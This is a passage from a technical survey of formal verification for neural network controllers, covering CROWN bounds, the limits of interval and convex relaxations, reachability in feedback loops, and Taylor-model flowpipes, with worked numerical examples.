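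The linear layers need no approximation. Let z be the input of a relu and let [l, u] be an interval that contains it. If l ≥ 0, then relu(z) = z throughout, and if u ≤ 0, then relu(z) = 0 throughout, so these units are linear too. Only an unstable unit, one with l < 0 < u, needs two separate lines:

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the graph's end points, (l, 0) and (u, u), and stays above the graph because relu is convex. The lower line passes through the origin. For positive z it lies below z because α is at most 1, and for negative z it lies below zero because α is at least 0.

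To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden units.
2. Replace each unit with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the linear formula for each z in terms of the previous layer, and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the input x remains, then maximize the resulting linear function over the box.

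A lower bound uses the opposite lines and minimizes at the end. To start, the procedure also needs each unit's interval [l, u]. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on using a CROWN-based tool for control problems, computes these intervals by running the same procedure with each hidden unit in turn as the output.

In the small network, both relu inputs lie in [−1, 3], so the upper line is ¾(z + 1). Both units have a positive weight, which gives

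y ≤ ¾(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + ¾(x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5.

The x₂ terms cancel before any interval is substituted. At x₁ = 2, the upper bound is 3.5, compared with 5 from plain intervals and a true maximum of 3. The lower lines with α = 1 give y ≥ 2x₁ − 1, whose minimum of −1 is the true minimum of y.

Smooth activation functions also fit between two lines. Where tanh is concave, for example, Zhang and colleagues bound it above by a tangent and below by the line joining its points at the ends of the input interval. Li and colleagues also bound products, which are common in equations of motion. If x ≥ a and y ≥ c, then (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, which rearranges to the linear lower bound xy ≥ cx + ay − ac. A verifier can therefore apply the backward procedure to the controller and the dynamics together.

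### The running example

The controller π(x) = relu(−x) − relu(x) has two hidden units. For x in [−1, 1], both −x and x lie in [−1, 1], so interval bound propagation puts each unit in [0, 1] and their difference in [−1, 1]. That is the exact range of π, but the interval doesn't capture how π depends on x, which matters a great deal once the network is in a feedback loop. At x = 1, the controller pushes back with π(1) = −1, but the interval also allows π(1) = 1, a push in the wrong direction.

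For affine bounds, l = −1 and u = 1 make the upper line ½z + ½. Choosing α = ½ makes the lower line ½z, so

½z ≤ relu(z) ≤ ½z + ½.

In the upper bound on π, the upper line replaces relu(−x), and the lower line replaces relu(x) because of its minus sign:

π(x) ≤ (−½x + ½) − ½x = −x + 0.5.

The lower bound uses the other two lines:

π(x) ≥ −½x − (½x + ½) = −x − 0.5.

Together they give

−x − 0.5 ≤ π(x) ≤ −x + 0.5.

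At x = 1 the action now lies between −1.5 and −0.5, which proves that the controller pushes in the right direction there. Over the whole box, however, the affine bounds allow actions from −1.5 to 1.5, a wider range than the plain interval. A verifier can compute both and exclude any action that either one rules out.

### Choosing the slopes

Other values of α give different bounds on the same controller:

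| α | Bounds on π(x) | Range over [−1, 1] | Largest gap between a bound and π(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5x ± 0.5 | [−1, 1] | 1 |
| ½ | −x ± 0.5 | [−1.5, 1.5] | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1.5x ± 0.5 | [−2, 2] | 1 |

A slope of 0 gives the tightest range and a slope of ½ follows the controller most closely, so the best choice depends on how the verifier uses the bounds next.

An older method, Fast-Lin, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which is ½ here. Zhang and colleagues instead choose the slope that minimizes the area between the lower line and relu. That area, ½[(1 − α)u² + αl²], is linear in α, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. Their rule sets α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. On a seven-layer image classifier with 1,024 units per layer, the average image change they could prove harmless was 26% larger than with Fast-Lin. The rule is still only a rule of thumb.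 For π, every slope gives the same area, so the rule sets α = 1, which gives the widest range in the table.

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a computer can search for the best values and stop after any number of steps with a valid bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searches by gradient descent. Each step computes how the final bound changes with each α, moves every α a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and resets any value that leaves [0, 1] to the nearest end. For the range of π, the upper bound is 1 + α, reached at x = −1, so the search lowers α to 0 and finds the exact maximum of 1.

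The natural alternative to optimizing the slopes is linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a linear function under linear constraints. A linear program can use the lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 at the same time, along with the upper line. If the intervals [l, u] of the hidden units are fixed, even the best slopes can only match its result. But in CROWN those intervals also depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so improving the slopes narrows the intervals and tightens the lines in later layers. A linear program has to treat the intervals as constants. In a test by Xu and colleagues, the optimized slopes soon gave a tighter bound than a linear program built on the original intervals. A new linear program built on the improved intervals gave a slightly tighter bound still.

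### A nearly exact network exists for every continuous function

The slack in interval bound propagation depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. The two networks

1 − relu(x) + relu(x − 1) and relu(1 − relu(x))

are equal for every x. Both return 1 for negative x, fall to 0 as x rises to 1, and stay there. For x in [0, 2], however, intervals give [−1, 2] for the first network and the exact range [0, 1] for the second. The outer relu in the second network cuts off impossible negative values, while the first network relies on two units cancelling each other.

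Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that a network with nearly exact interval bounds always exists. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, and let δ be any positive error. Then there is a relu network whose interval result N(B) satisfies

[m + δ, M − δ] ⊆ N(B) ⊆ [m − δ, M + δ]

for every box B in the domain, where m and M are the smallest and largest values of f on B. Choosing a box that consists of a single point shows that the network's output is also within δ of f.

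The proof uses the same cut-off trick. It divides the range of f into horizontal slices, each at most δ/2 high, and builds a small network for each slice. A cut-off in each network keeps its interval result within the height of the slice, however loose the calculation inside the network is. Slices well below or well above the values of f on B add no error. At most two slices at each end of the range of f on B can add error, so the total error at each end is at most δ.

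The computed interval bounds the new network's outputs but only approximates the range of f. In one example, f(x) = −x³ + 3x has the range [−2, 2] on [−1, 1], but the network's interval is [−2, 1.2]. The theorem allows this because δ is 1.6, but [−2, 1.2] isn't a sound bound on f. To use the theorem for control, an engineer would have to install the new network as the controller.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions. Their result applies to any activation function that can be used to build an increasing function that levels off on both sides, since a steep version of such a function acts as an on-off switch. They also show that the theorem is hard to use, because the construction grows exponentially with the size of the domain and, under standard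 assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient alternative works for every function.

Interval bounds are usually loose on networks trained in the ordinary way, but training a network to keep its own bounds tight can sometimes make them useful. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers this way. On handwritten digits, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, they reduced the best known verified error rate from 19.32% to 8.05%.

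### Limits even on simple functions

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Mirman, Baader and Vechev prove that interval analysis can't be perfect even on a task with only three points. The network has to give a negative output at x = −2, a positive one at x = 0 and a negative one at x = 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals around them don't overlap as long as their radius is below 1. No relu network, whatever its size or shape, lets interval analysis prove the correct sign around all three points for every radius below 1.

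The proof rests on a theorem about functions that take the same value at several inputs. If a network maps all the points of a set to one value v, then there is a box strictly inside the smallest box around that set whose interval result contains v. In the three-point task:

1. The output must be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right of it, so by continuity it is 0 at −1. For the same reason it is 0 at 1.
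2. By the theorem, some interval [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1 has an interval result that contains 0.
3. An interval around x = 0 with a radius below 1 contains [a, b], and its result must contain 0 too, because a larger input box never gives a smaller result.
4. Interval analysis therefore can't prove that the output is positive throughout that interval.

Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. The points are now 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the network must output −1 and +1 alternately. For any radius α between 0 and 1, interval analysis can't prove that the signs are correct within α of every point if there are at least 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up. With a radius of 0.5, nine points are enough to make the proof impossible. Networks with one hidden layer that have the correct signs exist for any number of points, so the limit comes from interval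 analysis.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

The function f(x) = 1 − |x| solves the three-point task. It equals −1 at −2 and 2, equals 1 at 0, and crosses zero at −1 and 1. Baader, Mirman and Vechev's theorem guarantees a network for it with δ = 0.1. Within radius R of x = 0, the smallest value of f is 1 − R, so the network's interval lower bound is at least 0.9 − R, which is positive for every radius below 0.9. The same calculation works for the other two points. A smaller δ allows radii closer to 1 but requires a new and usually larger network. Mirman and colleagues ask for one network that works for every radius below 1, which would require δ = 0. Their limit on networks with one hidden layer is also compatible with the theorem, whose construction uses several layers.

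Mirman and colleagues suggest that their results explain why provably robust accuracy was so far below ordinary accuracy. In 2021 the best provably robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, was about 60%, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem seems too weak to explain the gap on its own, because the range of radii it rules out can be arbitrarily small. The difficulty of finding suitable networks of a reasonable size is a more likely cause.

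### Do tighter relaxations escape the limits?

Intervals and affine bounds are convex relaxations: they replace the network's true set of input-output pairs with a larger convex set. The tightest relaxation that treats each relu separately is the triangle between the lines 0 and z and CROWN's upper line. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* which functions some relu network can compute so that these relaxations give exact bounds on every box.

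Tighter relaxations can be exact for more piecewise linear functions of one variable. Intervals can be exact for every such function that only rises or only falls, like π, but not for |x|. Affine bounds and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for every convex one, including |x|.

With two inputs, even the triangle is inexact for a function as simple as max(x, y), which can be written as y + relu(x − y). For x and y in [0, 1], the triangle's upper line gives a bound of ½(x + y) + ½, which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite relu network for max(x, y) makes the triangle exact on every box.

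Multi-neuron relaxations bound several units together. In the small network from earlier, the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 3.5, the same as CROWN. A relaxation that treats h₁ and h₂ jointly can add the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 4, which gives the exact bound y ≤ 3. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that these relaxations also have a limit. In their example, the first layer can output the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the first layer's outputs u₁ and u₂, and the true minimum is 1. Any convex set that contains both points must also contain the midpoint, where the function is 0, so a relaxation that handles one layer at a time can't prove a lower bound above 0.

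Mao and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large, and that a similar limit applies to relaxations that handle any fixed number of layers together and to networks with sigmoid or tanh units. They also find two ways to restore exact bounds. One is to rewrite the network with extra relu units that leave its function unchanged, although this can't make single-neuron relaxations exact in general. The other is to divide the input set into smaller convex pieces and bound each separately.

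## Why boxes grow in a feedback loop, and how to slow the growth

A tight bound on a network doesn't guarantee a tight bound on the system it controls. In the running example, plain interval arithmetic gives the exact range of the controller's output, but it makes the box of possible states 50% wider at every step, while the true set of states shrinks by half.

### Losing the link between state and action

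For x in [−1, 1], interval bound propagation puts the action π(x) in [−1, 1]. Inserting both intervals into the dynamics x⁺ = x + ½π(x) gives

x⁺ ∈ [−1, 1] + ½[−1, 1] = [−1.5, 1.5].

The true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. Under the rule x ≤ 0.6, the bound on the violation is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, although the true worst violation is zero. Each step multiplies the radius of the computed box by 1.5, so after k steps the computed radius is 1.5ᵏ, while the true radius is 0.5ᵏ. After ten steps, these are about 58 and 0.001.

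This is the dependency problem again. The state x enters the formula twice, directly and through π, and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as unrelated. A next state of 1.5 would require x = 1 and an action of 1 together, but the controller outputs 1 only at x = −1. With the controller switched off, the box would stay at [−1, 1], so by this calculation a stabilizing controller is worse than none. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) write in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* that the method "essentially treats neural networks controllers as adversaries".

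A tighter bound on the controller's range can't help here, because [−1, 1] is already exact. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) concluded in *ReachNN* that a verifier needs a simple function of the state that approximates the controller, and a bound on the approximation error, rather than just a range.

### The wrapping effect

Boxes can also grow when there is no controller at all. Take the square with corners at (±1, ±1) and turn it by 45 degrees about its centre at each step:

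x₁⁺ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, x₂⁺ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

Each variable appears only once in each formula, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each coordinate, [−√2, √2]. But the turned square stands on one corner, and the box around it has twice its area. The next step turns the whole box, including the four empty corners, and encloses the result in a larger box. The box's width grows by a factor of √2 per step. After eight steps the true square has made a full turn, while the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as it was at the start.

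Researchers call this the wrapping effect. It occurs because a box can't express a relation between two state variables, such as |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ √2 for the square on its corner. The running example has no wrapping effect, since it has only one state variable and a continuous function maps an interval to an interval. All of its growth comes from treating the state and the action as independent.

Wrapping can make a stable system look unstable. If each step also shrinks the square by 20%, the true square is about 0.17 times its original width after a full turn, but the box is about 2.7 times as wide as at the start.

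Some papers, including *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023), use "wrapping" for any error that builds up around the loop. That paper traces the exponential growth of its boxes to three sources: how fast the closed-loop system drives nearby states apart, how wide the starting box is, and how loose the bounds on the network are. The narrower meaning of wrapping is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a method that restores the link between state and action can still produce wrapping error in that sense.

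### Substituting affine bounds into the dynamics

The affine bounds from the previous section, −x − 0.5 ≤ π(x) ≤ −x + 0.5, preserve some of the link. The verifier has to substitute them into the dynamics before it takes the range:

½x − 0.25 ≤ x + ½π(x) ≤ ½x + 0.25.

The controller's −½x now cancels half of the x in the dynamics, as it does in the true system. Over [−1, 1], the next state lies in [−0.75, 0.75], and the bound on the violation falls from 0.9 to 0.15. This still doesn't prove that the first step satisfies the rule, but the box now shrinks by a quarter at each step. After two steps its upper end is 0.5625, which satisfies the rule. For closed loops of this kind, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) turns the search for the worst next state into a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

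These affine bounds use the slope α = ½ for the lower line of each relu. Other slopes give very different results:

| Bounds on the controller | Range of the action | Range of the next state | Bound on the violation | Radius after k steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−1, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | 0.9 | 1.5ᵏ |
| Affine, α = 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | 0.4 | 1 |
| Affine, α = ½ | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.75, 0.75] | 0.15 | 0.75ᵏ |
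| Affine, α = 1 | [−2, 2] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 | 0.5ᵏ |

The slope α that gives the loosest range for the action gives the exact range for the next state. The action is largest at x = −1, where the upper bound on π is exact if α = 0, but the next state is largest at x = 1, where the upper bound on π is exact if α = 1. The resulting upper bounds are 1 + α for the action and 1 − ½α for the next state, so raising α loosens the first and tightens the second.

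Gradient descent on the slopes must therefore minimize the bound on the next state, which leads to α = 1 and proves that the rule holds. Minimizing the bound on the action instead leads to α = 0 and leaves a violation of 0.4.

### Bounding several steps at once

Affine bounds preserve the link between state and action within a step, but the verifier still puts a box around the result at the end of the step, so the wrapping effect remains. To avoid it, the verifier can treat several steps as one composed function of the starting state and compute the range only after the last one. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, call the step-by-step calculation "concrete" and the composed one "symbolic".

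Composing two steps removes all the growth from the turning square. Together they turn it by 90 degrees, which maps (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁) and the box exactly onto itself. Composing more steps isn't always better. Three steps turn the square by 135 degrees and leave it on a corner again, so each group of three widens the box by √2. Over 24 steps, computing a new box after every step makes it 4,096 times as wide, and computing one after every third step makes it 16 times as wide, but the box doesn't grow if it is computed after every second step.

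In the running example, composing steps doesn't tighten the bound if the slopes stay at ½. Two composed steps give an upper bound of 0.5625, the same as two single steps, because there is no wrapping to remove. Composition also doesn't remove the slack in the lines around each relu.

Real systems fall between these extremes. In a pendulum example from *OVERT* (2021), one-step sets took less than 4 minutes to compute but were too loose to prove the safety rule. Combining two 10-step bounds, one 5-step bound and 22 one-step bounds proved it in just under 12 minutes. The gain was smaller in a more complex example, partly because the composed problems became too large and the method had to return to boxes sooner.

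In the extreme case, which *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls "one-shot reachability", a single composition covers all the steps from the starting box to the horizon. This avoids intermediate boxes but often requires too much computation. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) describes scalability as the key challenge for multi-step analysis. According to Jafarpour and colleagues, the computation CROWN requires grows with the square of the number of layers. A composition of t steps has t times as many layers as a single step, so bounding it should take about t² times as much computation.

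Exact methods have a similar problem. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes reachable sets exactly with hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous variables with on/off variables. The description grows in proportion to the total number of unstable relus over all the steps so far. To keep its size below a chosen limit, the method replaces the exact graph of some relus with the triangle relaxation, which makes the set looser.

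Composing m steps at a time also leaves some steps unchecked. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that m-step computations alone give reachable sets only at multiples of m. The system could violate the safety rule at a step in between, so the verifier has to bound those steps separately.

Rober and How reduce the computation by composing steps only where a looser box would make the proof fail. Their method, CARV, computes one-step boxes until one touches the unsafe set. It then recomputes that box with a multi-step bound from an earlier box, going back no further than a chosen limit. If that fails, it builds a chain of multi-step bounds from the starting box and tries again. A run's violation is the maximum over its steps, so a very loose box doesn't raise the bound on the run's violation as long as its own violation is zero and CARV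 can tighten the later boxes computed from it.

Rober and How tested this on a robot that moves at constant speed while a network steers it past two round obstacles, for 52 steps:

- Multi-step bounds from the starting box took 390 seconds for the first 40 steps and then ran out of memory. All 52 would have taken an estimated 864 seconds, which roughly fits a cost per bound that grows with t².
- Splitting the starting box into small pieces proved safety in 540 seconds.
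- A fixed schedule, with a multi-step bound every 10 steps and one-step boxes in between, took 9.7 seconds, but two of its boxes touched an obstacle.
- CARV, with a limit of 10 steps, proved safety in 9.3 seconds. It needed only one-step boxes until step 35.

The fixed schedule worked only with an interval of 8 steps, among tested intervals from 6 to 24. Short compositions leave much of the wrapping in place, while long intervals give the one-step boxes between compositions more time to grow. CARV succeeded with every limit from 8 upward. With a limit of 24, it could still prove safety after Rober and How enlarged the radius of both obstacles by 0.29. No method that uses boxes could succeed beyond 0.33, so CARV had removed most of the slack it could.

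### Tracking the faces of a moving box

In continuous time, a verifier can recover much of the link between state and action with less computation. A state that moves continuously can leave a box only through one of its faces. To bound how fast the upper end of xᵢ might rise, the verifier therefore needs to consider only the states on the face where xᵢ is at its upper end.

Suppose the box is lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ and the closed-loop system follows ẋ = f(x). The tightest rule of this kind moves the ends at the speeds

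- dlᵢ/dt = the smallest value of fᵢ on the face xᵢ = lᵢ
- duᵢ/dt = the largest value of fᵢ on the face xᵢ = uᵢ

For n state variables, this is a differential equation with 2n variables, called an embedding system. A single trajectory of the embedding system gives, for each moment, a box containing every state the original system could be in at that moment.

Exact minima and maxima are usually too hard to compute. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses mixed monotonicity, which separates the influences that push a variable up from those that push it down. For ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₃, the lower end of x₁ moves at speed l₂ − u₃ and the upper end at u₂ − l₃. The paper treats the action as one of these influences and bounds it with CROWN. The first version of the method required a decomposition function, which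 expresses this separation, for the physical system. The npinterval toolbox, by Harapanahalli and colleagues, removed this requirement by building the embedding automatically from inclusion functions. It computes CROWN's affine bounds once for the whole box and evaluates them on each face.

A continuous version of the running example, ẋ = π(x), shows the benefit of the affine bound. If a single interval bounds the action over the whole box [−r, r], the upper end can move outward at speed r, so the box grows exponentially. The true speed on the upper face x = r is −r, and the affine bound with α = ½ gives a speed of at most −r + ½r = −½r, so the box shrinks.

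With more than one variable, a face contains many states, and the action can still vary on it. Jafarpour and colleagues compare three treatments on the system

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + a, with a = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

They look for a box |x₁| ≤ r₁, |x₂| ≤ r₂ that no trajectory can leave, which would prove safety for all time. On the left and right faces, every treatment requires r₁ to be at least half of r₂. The difference appears on the top face, where x₂ = r₂:

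1. If the action can take any value from its range over the whole box, no box works. At the point (0, r₂), the method allows the action 3r₂, although the controller's action there is −3r₂. Then ẋ₂ = −2r₂ + 3r₂ = r₂, so the state could leave.
2. If the method bounds the action on the top face alone, ẋ₂ is at most 4r₁ − 5r₂. The box works if r₁ is at most 1.25 times r₂.
3. If the method substitutes the controller's formula first, x₁ − 3x₁ becomes −2x₁, and ẋ₂ is at most 2r₁ − 5r₂. The box works if r₁ is at most 2.5 times r₂.

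When a neural network controls a system with nonlinear dynamics, the third treatment combines affine bounds on the network with bounds on the derivatives of the dynamics. It usually takes more computation than the second, but it captures, to first order, how the state and the action interact. Jafarpour and colleagues ran their methods on examples with up to 200 state variables, and the largest example was a line of vehicles.

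Embedding systems don't remove the wrapping effect. If the square turns continuously, with ẋ₁ = −x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁, the largest outward speed on a face equals the radius r. The radius therefore grows as eᵗ, and after a full turn, at t = 2π, the box is about 535 times as wide. The eight separate turns of 45 degrees gave a factor of only 16 because they put a new box around the square less often. The growth factor doesn't depend on the size of the starting square. Jafarpour and colleagues note more generally that even the tightest embedding can have an error proportional to the size of the starting set.

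The argument about faces also assumes that the controller responds to the current state. Under a zero-order hold, the action depends on the last reading, and a state that is now on a face may have been in the middle of the box when that reading was taken. A sound bound must therefore cover the actions for every state in the box at the last reading, unless the method tracks how each state has moved since. Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval, can track this movement.

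The newer toolbox immrax brings interval analysis and affine bounds to JAX, a library that runs numerical programs on graphics processors. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) uses it to prove that a quadrotor's trajectories draw closer together over time. The tightness of the bounds still depends on how the condition is written. In the paper's one-variable illustration, the proof requires that a quantity never be positive. Interval arithmetic on the fully multiplied-out expression gives [−5.75, 1.5], which includes positive values and so doesn't prove the condition. Factoring out a common term narrows the interval to [−5, 0], which is enough.

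### When the dynamics are a network too

A trained dynamics model takes the state and the action as inputs and outputs the next state. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) passes a box of states and a box of actions through such a model layer by layer and proves that the result contains every possible next state. This suits planning, where the action has not yet been chosen and any state may occur with any action. With a fixed controller, the action depends on the state, and the method loses this dependence in the same way as before.

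Li and colleagues instead join the controller and the dynamics model into one computation graph, a list of elementary operations in which each uses the results of earlier ones. CROWN's backward procedure then runs through both networks. It does not replace the action with an interval in the final formula, so terms from the two networks can cancel.

Suppose an engineer trains a network to imitate the dynamics of the running example and happens to get a perfect copy:

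m(x, a) = relu(x + ½a) − relu(−x − ½a).

This equals x + ½a for every x and a. Passing separate intervals for x and a through it gives [−1.5, 1.5] again. Using slopes of ½ throughout the joined graph gives [−1.125, 1.125] and a violation of at most 0.525. This bound is tighter than 0.9 but looser than the 0.15 obtained with the known equation, because the model's two relus add their own slack.

Using different slopes in the two networks removes all of the slack. With α = 1 in the controller, z = x + ½π(x) lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. With α = 0 in the model, relu(z) − relu(−z) is at most ½z + 0.25, which is at most 0.5. This is the true maximum, so the rule holds for the model. A search over the slopes of the joined graph could find this combination, but a search that tightened only the controller's range would again return α = 0 for the controller.

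To compute reachability over many steps, Li and colleagues put a new box around the state after each step, so the wrapping effect remains. Reducing it requires a longer graph that adds a copy of both networks for each additional step, so a ten-step bound has to pass through twenty networks.

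## Flowpipes and Taylor models for continuous time

A physical system keeps moving between the readings at which its controller acts. The running example describes such a system if ẋ = a and the action a = π(x) stays constant for half a second after each reading. The state at the next reading is then x + ½π(x), as before, but the reachable set over the control period also contains every state in between, x + tπ(x) for t between 0 and 0.5.

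These paths are straight lines, so their extremes occur at the readings. But in general the worst state can fall between two readings, as in the head-on aircraft encounter. Shorter steps shrink the gaps between readings but don't eliminate them.

A flowpipe is a sequence of sets, one for each short step of the control period. Each set contains every state the system can be in at any moment of its step. The embedding systems of the previous section produce a flowpipe made of boxes. Many other tools build the sets from Taylor models, which also record how the current state depends on the starting state.

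### Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function f on a box D is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval called the remainder, such that

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

Wang and colleagues point out that p can be any polynomial, not just one from a Taylor series. A plain interval is a Taylor model with a constant polynomial. A pair of affine bounds with the same slope is a Taylor model of degree one.

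The function x − x² on [0, 1] shows the advantage. Interval arithmetic computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], because it treats x and x² as unrelated. Now write x = 0.5 + z, with z between −0.5 and 0.5, and multiply out:

(0.5 + z) − (0.25 + z + z²) = 0.25 − z².

The linear terms cancel before any interval appears. Since z² lies in [0, 0.25], the result is [0, 0.25], which is the exact range. The remainder is zero here because the polynomial is the function itself.

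To add two Taylor models, a tool adds the polynomials and adds the remainders. Multiplication produces terms of higher degree, so the tool fixes an order k and moves all terms above it into the remainder, as *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) describes. For example, the square of the model z + e, with z in [−0.5, 0.5] and e anywhere in [−0.01, 0.01], is z² + 2ze + e². At order 2, the polynomial is z² and the remainder is [−0.01, 0.0101]. At order 1, z² also goes into the remainder, which becomes [−0.01, 0.2601]. A higher order gives tighter models but more terms to store and multiply.

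Researchers were using Taylor models to enclose trajectories by the late 1990s, long before applying them to systems with neural network controllers. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) mentions applications from solar system dynamics to beam physics, and says the method avoids the wrapping effect "to very high order".

### One flowpipe step

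Flow*, the tool behind several of the verifiers in this field, builds each segment by Picard iteration. For a differential equation ẋ = f(x) with starting state x₀, the Picard operator takes any candidate trajectory g and returns a new one:

x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(s)) ds.

The operator leaves only the true trajectory unchanged. Applying it repeatedly therefore improves a rough guess, and it also provides a way to check whether an error bound is large enough.

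Take ẋ = −x with x₀ in [0.9, 1.1], a step of 0.1, and polynomials up to order 2 in t. The iteration starts from the constant trajectory x₀:

1. The first application gives x₀ − x₀t.
2. The second gives p = x₀(1 − t + t²/2).

The exact solution is x₀e⁻ᵗ, and p matches its series up to t². Flow* doesn't know the exact solution, so it guesses a remainder, say ±0.0003, and applies the operator to p + e, where e can be any error within the guess. The result is

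p − x₀t³/6 − ∫₀ᵗ e ds.

The cubic term lies between −0.000184 and 0. Integrating an error of at most 0.0003 over at most 0.1 seconds gives at most 0.00003. The new remainder is therefore about [−0.00022, 0.00003], which lies inside ±0.0003, so Flow* accepts the guess.

A guess of ±0.0001 fails because the operator maps it to about [−0.0002, 0.00001], which extends outside the guess. The tool enlarges the guess and tries again. Once a guess passes, the tool can apply the operator to the new, smaller remainder to tighten it further. A second application here gives about [−0.00019, 0.00003], while the true error of p reaches −0.00018.

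At t = 0.1 the accepted model is 0.905x₀ ± 0.0003, so the state lies in [0.8142, 0.9958]. The true range is about [0.8144, 0.9953]. The whole segment, from t = 0 to t = 0.1, lies in [0.8142, 1.1003].

For comparison, suppose a verifier uses only intervals. During the step x stays in [0.79, 1.1], so it moves down by between 0.079 and 0.11. Subtracting this from [0.9, 1.1] gives [0.79, 1.021], which is 15% wider than the starting interval, although the true set shrinks by almost 10%. The result is too wide because the interval method includes the impossible case where the largest state moves at the speed of the smallest.

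### Why the check is a proof

*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) states the theorem behind the check. For a given starting state, if the Picard operator maps every continuous curve within p + I to a curve within p + I, then at least one of these curves maps to itself, by Schauder's fixed-point theorem. Only the true trajectory maps to itself, so it must lie within p + I.

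They also work through a nonlinear case, ẋ = x² from [1, 1.25] over 0.125 seconds. The candidate polynomial p is x₀ + x₀²t, and the guessed remainder e is ±0.125. Squaring p + e adds 2pe + e² to p². Since p is at most 1.5, these added terms lie in [−0.375, 0.391], and integration multiplies them by at most 0.125. Adding the higher-order terms that p leaves out gives a new remainder of about [−0.047, 0.083]. This lies inside ±0.125, so the guess passes.

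Flowpipe steps have to be short because the integration factor grows with the step length. For ẋ = −x, a step of length h turns a guessed remainder of size R into one of at most hR, plus the cubic term. If h is 1 or more, the new remainder never fits inside the guess, however large R is. Faster dynamics need shorter steps, so a tool often takes many flowpipe steps within one control period.

The next step begins with the model 0.905x₀ ± 0.0003 in place of x₀. After many steps the polynomial becomes long, and the accumulated remainders, which are boxes, grow through the wrapping effect. Flow* and another tool, Ariadne, therefore use a technique called preconditioning, which splits the calculation into two models. One maps the original starting states to local coordinates that fit the current set, and the other describes the motion during the current step in those coordinates. Ariadne can also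 build the polynomial directly from the Taylor series of the motion. *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) reports that this method gives sharper error bounds than Picard iteration after fewer iterations.

The theorem's guarantee holds only if the software carries out the check correctly. Qian and Platzer wrote a checker in the proof assistant Lean and ran it on 17 flowpipes from standard benchmarks without neural networks. It certified all 8 from Ariadne and rejected all 9 from Flow* and JuliaReach, another Taylor-model tool. Eight of the 9 rejected flowpipes failed the remainder check at the first step. A rejected enclosure may still contain every trajectory, since the check is sufficient but not necessary. But Qian and Platzer also uncovered implementation faults that let them produce incorrect enclosures on other problems.

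### How the network enters the flowpipe

A flowpipe tool can represent the zero-order hold by adding the action to the state as an extra variable with ȧ = 0. The action then needs its own Taylor model, in terms of the same x₀ as the state.

For the running example, the affine bounds from earlier provide one: π(x₀) = −x₀ + e, with e in [−0.5, 0.5]. The flowpipe is then

x₀ + t(−x₀ + e) = (1 − t)x₀ + te.

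For x₀ in [−1, 1], the flowpipe's radius falls steadily from 1 to 0.75 over the half second. If the flowpipe were computed using only the range of the action, [−1, 1], its radius would grow from 1 to 1.5. The polynomial in x₀ preserves the relation between state and action throughout the period.

Researchers have found several ways to get such a model from a larger network. In ReachNN, Huang and colleagues treat the controller as a black box and fit one polynomial to it. They use Bernstein polynomials, which are weighted averages of the function's values on an evenly spaced grid. For a function f on [a, b], the polynomial of order k is

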